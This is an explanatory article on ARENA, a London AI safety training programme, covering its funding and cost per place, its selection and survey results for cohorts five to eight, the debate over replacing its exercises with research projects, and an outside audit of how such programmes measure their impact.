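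ARENA thanked Coefficient Giving again after the eighth cohort, which suggests that the support continued in 2026, but no amount for that year appears to be public. The same funder also gave LISA £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), after earlier grants of £563,600 and £640,000. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in this kind of training, ARENA could lose its budget and its office at about the same time. LISA seems to have been aware of the risk to its own funding, because its advertisement for a chief executive asked for someone to widen the donor base.

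### What a place costs

The 2025 grant gives the best estimate of what ARENA costs now. If it paid for only the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts, it covered 84 people at about £10,100 each (the original £817,200 would have been about £9,700 each). Including the seventh cohort is reasonable because ARENA counted it as part of "our 2025 grant period", even though it took place in 2026. If the grant also covered the eighth cohort, the figure would fall to about £7,700.

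The estimate could be too high or too low for other reasons. Some of the grant may have paid for the public course material, which benefits many people who never come to London. But if LISA charges ARENA less than the desks and meals cost, LISA's own grants cover the difference. Any smaller donors would also add to the total.

ARENA pays for participants' travel to and from London, any visa costs, housing and food, but doesn't give them a stipend. It says it wants to make sure money doesn't stop anyone from taking part. This support must help, but someone with rent or a family to support still has to go up to five weeks without pay.

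After the fourth cohort, a reader on LessWrong complained that ARENA had published its results without saying what the programme cost. The reader also doubted that, compared with a weekend hackathon, five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way for people to find out that AI safety didn't suit them. ARENA replied that it was confident of being among the most cost-effective programmes of its kind, because it selected strong participants and paid no stipends. It added, correctly, that a hackathon teaches far less. But the reader had asked about testing whether the work suits someone, and a hackathon probably does some of that for much less money. ARENA's reply also left out the budget, so another reader had to look up the grant.

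Per participant, TARA's Saturday course in Australia cost less than a twentieth of ARENA's estimated cost, though it relied on free venues and volunteers. Most of the difference pays for things TARA didn't try to provide, such as full-time teaching and a month among researchers at LISA. Whether those are worth another £9,000 or more per person depends on how many participants go on to do safety work they would not otherwise have done.

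## Who took part, and what the results show (2024 to 2026)

ARENA judges each cohort by how well the programme found strong participants, taught them technical skills, connected them to the AI safety community, and sped up their move into safety work. Most of its evidence comes from surveys of the participants. It has published impact reports on the second cohort and on the fourth to the eighth. There appears to be none for the third or, so far, for the ninth.

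### Who gets in

Applicants still fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. For the eighth cohort, this ran from 24 February to 15 April 2026. ARENA looks mainly at applicants' technical ability, especially in Python, and at how likely they are to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. The second criterion is also its main safeguard against training capabilities researchers. ARENA still advertises in fairly narrow places, such as its own mailing list and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Hindmarch, who comments on LessWrong as JamesH, wrote that ARENA uses the form to look for evidence of real engagement with safety research, but that someone who follows the field shouldn't need hours to fill it in.

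| Cohort | Applications | Selected | Completed the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | about 330 | 33 | 28 |
| 6.0 | about 280 | 31 | 27 |
| 7.0 | about 370 | 34 | 29, including 4 people accepted from earlier rounds |
| 8.0 | 571 | 35 | 26 |

Applications doubled in the nine months between the sixth and eighth rounds, and the share of applicants that ARENA selected fell from about 11% to 6%.

The mix of participants has varied between cohorts. The sixth included four undergraduates, and ARENA reported ages from 18 to 53. Software engineers who wanted to change careers made up much of the seventh, and ten of its 29 participants were women. The eighth was the most academic. Twelve of its 26 members had or were working towards a doctorate, in fields as different as epidemiology and particle physics, and only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year. Eight members, nearly a third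 of the cohort, were already in the field, having come from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

### What the ratings show

Since the fifth cohort, participants have filled in one survey before the first day and another on the last day, rating their skills in both from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). ARENA also surveyed the fourth cohort twice, but based its analysis mainly on the second survey. The table shows the average ratings for the later cohorts and how long participants thought they would have needed to learn the material alone.

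| Cohort | Enjoyment | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 9.3 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 weeks |
| 6.0 | 8.9 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 weeks |
| 7.0 | 9.7 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 weeks |
| 8.0 | 8.8 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 weeks |

ARENA surveyed everyone who finished the seventh and eighth cohorts, so these averages include any participants who disliked the course. They exclude one person who left the eighth cohort partway through.

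Confidence ratings rose in every subject in all four cohorts, and rose most in evaluations. But all four cohorts also estimated that evaluations would be the quickest of the three subjects to learn alone, at 1.6 weeks or less. A large rise in confidence can therefore come from a week that saved participants little time.

The estimates of self-study time would be more useful to a funder. Each total adds up the estimates for four taught weeks, including the optional first one, so the eighth cohort thought ARENA had saved them 5.6 weeks. That would be a poor return on about £10,000 a person if it were the only benefit, but the estimate assumes that people would have kept studying on their own, and many wouldn't have. One participant wrote that ARENA hadn't taught them the material so much faster, but had "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

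Self-ratings can be too high or too low. Some people in the sixth cohort said they hadn't known at the start how much there was to learn, so they had rated themselves too highly and the survey understated their progress. To check for this, ARENA asked the seventh cohort how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth cohort, most thought their first ratings had been about right, but a sizeable minority thought they had been too low and only two thought they had been too high, so the survey probably overstates that cohort's gains.

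The scores are also hard to interpret, as ARENA's own explanations show. ARENA said the seventh cohort's high self-ratings in reinforcement learning and evaluations fitted its impression of an especially strong group. The eighth cohort rated itself lower, but ARENA said this did not mean the group was weaker, and suggested that academics from other fields were more aware of what they didn't know. That may well be true, but if modesty can move an average by a whole point, small differences between cohorts' scores are very weak evidence of differences in skill.

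Questions about particular tasks are somewhat better, because people have a clearer idea of what they are rating. In the eighth cohort, confidence in building an agent with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, rose from 2.9 to 7.6, and confidence in building a simple transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2. These are still only ratings of confidence. ARENA already gives every applicant a coding test, so it could measure skill directly by setting a short practical task on the first day and a similar one on the last.

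The published figures also contain some mistakes:

- ARENA gave the sixth cohort's enjoyment as 8.9 in its report on that cohort, and as 8.7 in the next.
- It gave the sixth cohort two different starting scores for interpretability (3.7 and 3.4) and for evaluations (4.2 and 3.9). The lower scores are identical to the fifth cohort's, so they are probably left over from the earlier report.
- ARENA first put the fifth cohort's applications at about 350, and later at about 330.
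- For the eighth cohort, it wrote in one place that it had made 30 offers and in another that it had selected 35 people, of whom eight couldn't come. The second version fits the 27 who started. The final interpretability score is 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another.

None of these changes the overall picture, though they are a reason not to read much into a difference of a few tenths.

### What the job figures show

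At the end of the eighth cohort, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. ARENA acknowledged that all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of whom said this was a direct result of being at ARENA or LISA. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one intended to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

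ARENA was too generous in calling this "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", because the six people with jobs already belonged to that pool. It was also too generous in describing the two people whose hiring processes began at ARENA as "counterfactual placements", because neither had a job yet.

Eight of the fifth cohort's 28 participants had confirmed positions, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students, but ARENA said that most of the eight already had these offers when they arrived. If "most" means at least five, the course could have led to at most three of the positions.

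| Cohort | Already in safety work on arrival | Confirmed full-time posts at the end | Hiring processes participants credited to ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 8 | 8, most of them held beforehand | not reported |
| 6.0 | 1 | 4, timing unclear | at least 2 |
| 7.0 | 3 | none reported | 1 |
| 8.0 | 8 | 6, all of them held beforehand | 2 |

The two cohorts with the most people already in the field also finished with the most positions, as one would expect if the count mainly reflects whom ARENA admitted. The seventh cohort enjoyed the course more than any other cohort did and reported no confirmed positions. Of the 110 people in these four cohorts, at most seven got a full-time safety position through the course by its last day, three from the fifth cohort and four from the sixth. One more person in the sixth found a part-time role through ARENA.

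Seven is a low number, but it was counted on the last day of the course. Hiring often takes months, and participants had just spent five weeks writing code all day, so if ARENA helps people get jobs, most of the effect should come later. The course may also help people who already have a job do it better, as participants with offers in the fifth cohort hoped, and a count of placements wouldn't measure that.

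The most useful missing figure is how many former participants work in AI safety a year or two after the programme. In its 2026 calls for the eighth and ninth cohorts, ARENA again named places where alumni had gone, including research programmes such as LASR Labs and Pivotal, without giving totals.

TARA, the Saturday course in Australia, tracked 15 of its 19 graduates from spring 2025 and found that nine had secured a fellowship or a safety role within a year. Even if the four it didn't track found nothing, nearly half of the graduates succeeded. TARA can't tell how many would have done so anyway, but its follow-up suggests that ARENA, which has a much larger budget, could also track most of its alumni.

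### The proposal to replace the teaching

Lovkush Agarwal, who posts on LessWrong as TheManxLoiner, wanted ARENA to stop teaching its exercises. Agarwal had taken ARENA, worked as a TA on the sixth cohort and become a research manager at MATS. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* (2026), Agarwal argued that the exercises don't teach what safety researchers most need. Each exercise is small and has a right answer that tests can check, whereas researchers have to decide which experiment to run, set up the computers, work with AI coding tools and cope with not knowing whether an idea will work.

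Under the proposal, applicants would learn the main content of the existing exercises beforehand and take a test on it. An optional first week would cover practical research engineering and skills such as project management. Participants would then do four research projects of a week each:

1. interpretability
2. evaluations
3. fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, to produce models with a particular flaw for researchers to study
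4. a subject of their choice, or contributions to open-source software

Researchers from programmes such as MATS would act as mentors for a week at a time, which would also give them practice at mentoring.

Agarwal also claimed that ARENA's biggest benefit to the field was as a signal to other programmes. Many participants had done safety research before they came. At least four people from ARBOx, the two-week version in Oxford, had gone on to competitive fellowships at Anthropic, LASR Labs and MATS. It is unclear what ARENA's other three weeks add if two are enough to win such places.

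In the comments below the post, Agarwal said "signalling" might be the wrong word. The four people from ARBOx probably had a good chance of getting those fellowships anyway, because all these programmes select for the same qualities. If selection explains the results, participants would have done equally well had ARENA turned them down, whereas signalling would mean that ARENA does change people's careers, but by impressing whoever reads their next application, even if they learned nothing.

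Hindmarch liked the idea of week-long projects but thought they should be a separate programme, and that they would probably need more help from TAs if people early in their careers took part. Hindmarch also thought the evidence for signalling was weak, because the success of people from ARBOx could equally mean that finishing a structured course makes someone a better applicant, and ARENA's participants had reported getting better at tasks that matter in research.

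Hindmarch then said that ARENA had looked at what happened to people on the borderline of selection, and found that attending had an effect on them. This is the most relevant evidence in the exchange, but ARENA has not published the analysis. Hindmarch added that signalling might explain the effect, and that this was why ARENA surveyed people before and after the course.

This comparison is much more informative than a survey, because someone who just gets in and someone who just misses out should be about equally able. A real difference between them would count against the claim that ARENA only selects people who would have succeeded anyway. As Hindmarch said, the comparison could not separate learning from signalling. The surveys can't either, since someone can learn a lot and still get a job mainly because ARENA is on their CV. The finding is also hard to weigh because ARENA has not said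 how many people it looked at, which outcomes it counted or how large the effect was.

Agarwal then accepted that ARENA was better than no ARENA, because people work much harder there than they would alone. Hindmarch expected that four weeks of projects would be better still for people who already knew the material, but doubted that enough such people would apply, since most people struggle to get through the exercises alone. Hindmarch also pointed out that there are already many research programmes and relatively few that teach. This is a good reason for ARENA to keep teaching, though it gets weaker as AI coding tools take over more of the work that people practise in the exercises.

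James Lester, who worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, called the signalling story "at best incomplete". ARBOx participants gave an average score of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether it had helped them develop technical skills, and much lower scores to statements about signalling. Lester warned that such answers at the end of a course can mislead, and said a six-month follow-up was under way. Another problem is that participants can tell whether they learned something but can rarely see why a later programme accepted them.

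A former ARENA participant who had since completed MATS was closer to Agarwal's view. They thought much of the most valuable material could fit into one week, and that solving the exercises had not made them noticeably better at research. They most valued the confidence, the validation of getting in, the friends they made and the people at LISA. Some of that value is signalling, partly to themselves. If a place on ARENA persuades a capable person to try for a career in safety, that is a useful result that a coding test would not measure.

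Another commenter doubted that the projects would work in a week, because participants would be rusty on the material and would lose hours to problems with their tools. The commenter also thought the entry test would keep out talented programmers who had no time to prepare. ARENA has kept its weeks of teaching, but the eighth cohort also had a hackathon, and participants liked having both that research project and the capstone.

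### The missing comparison group

ARENA has not published its comparison, which is common among AI safety talent programmes. In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited 17 of them, including ARENA and MATS, and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes. The specialist credited ARENA and MATS with reporting more modest figures than some others and stating their limitations.

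The auditor proposed regression discontinuity, a more formal version of what Hindmarch described. A programme ranks its past applicants by the score it gave them and checks what share at each score were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. That share should rise gradually with the score. If it jumps at the cutoff, the programme probably caused the jump, because little else changes there. Much of the information is public on LinkedIn, so nobody would have to fill in a survey, although the programmes would need consent or another legal basis for using old applications this way.

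ARENA's small size makes its effect hard to measure this way. If it compared the ten applicants just above the admission cutoff with the ten just below it in each of five cohorts, each group would have 50 people. If 60% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected were later working in AI safety, the difference would be barely statistically significant. A smaller effect could easily justify the programme's cost and still go undetected. The auditor therefore recommended pooling data from several programmes.

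Some people who run such programmes objected. A member of MATS's staff said that MATS's main aim was to get people into safety careers faster, even if many would have got there eventually, and that choosing applicants by lottery would waste the time of scarce mentors. However, the auditor's design does not need a lottery, and it could also measure speed by comparing how long each group took to find a first job.

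Someone from ML4Good made the better objection that most of a programme's impact may come from its two or three best participants, who are never near the cutoff. The auditor answered that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but a comparison at the cutoff can't test it. The comparison would therefore be more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for extra places than to one deciding whether the programme should exist.

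The audit also raised the question of how often a former participant gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, in which case the field gains nobody. Studies of applicants can't answer this. Someone would have to ask employers who else was on the shortlist, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on that. ML4Good responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.
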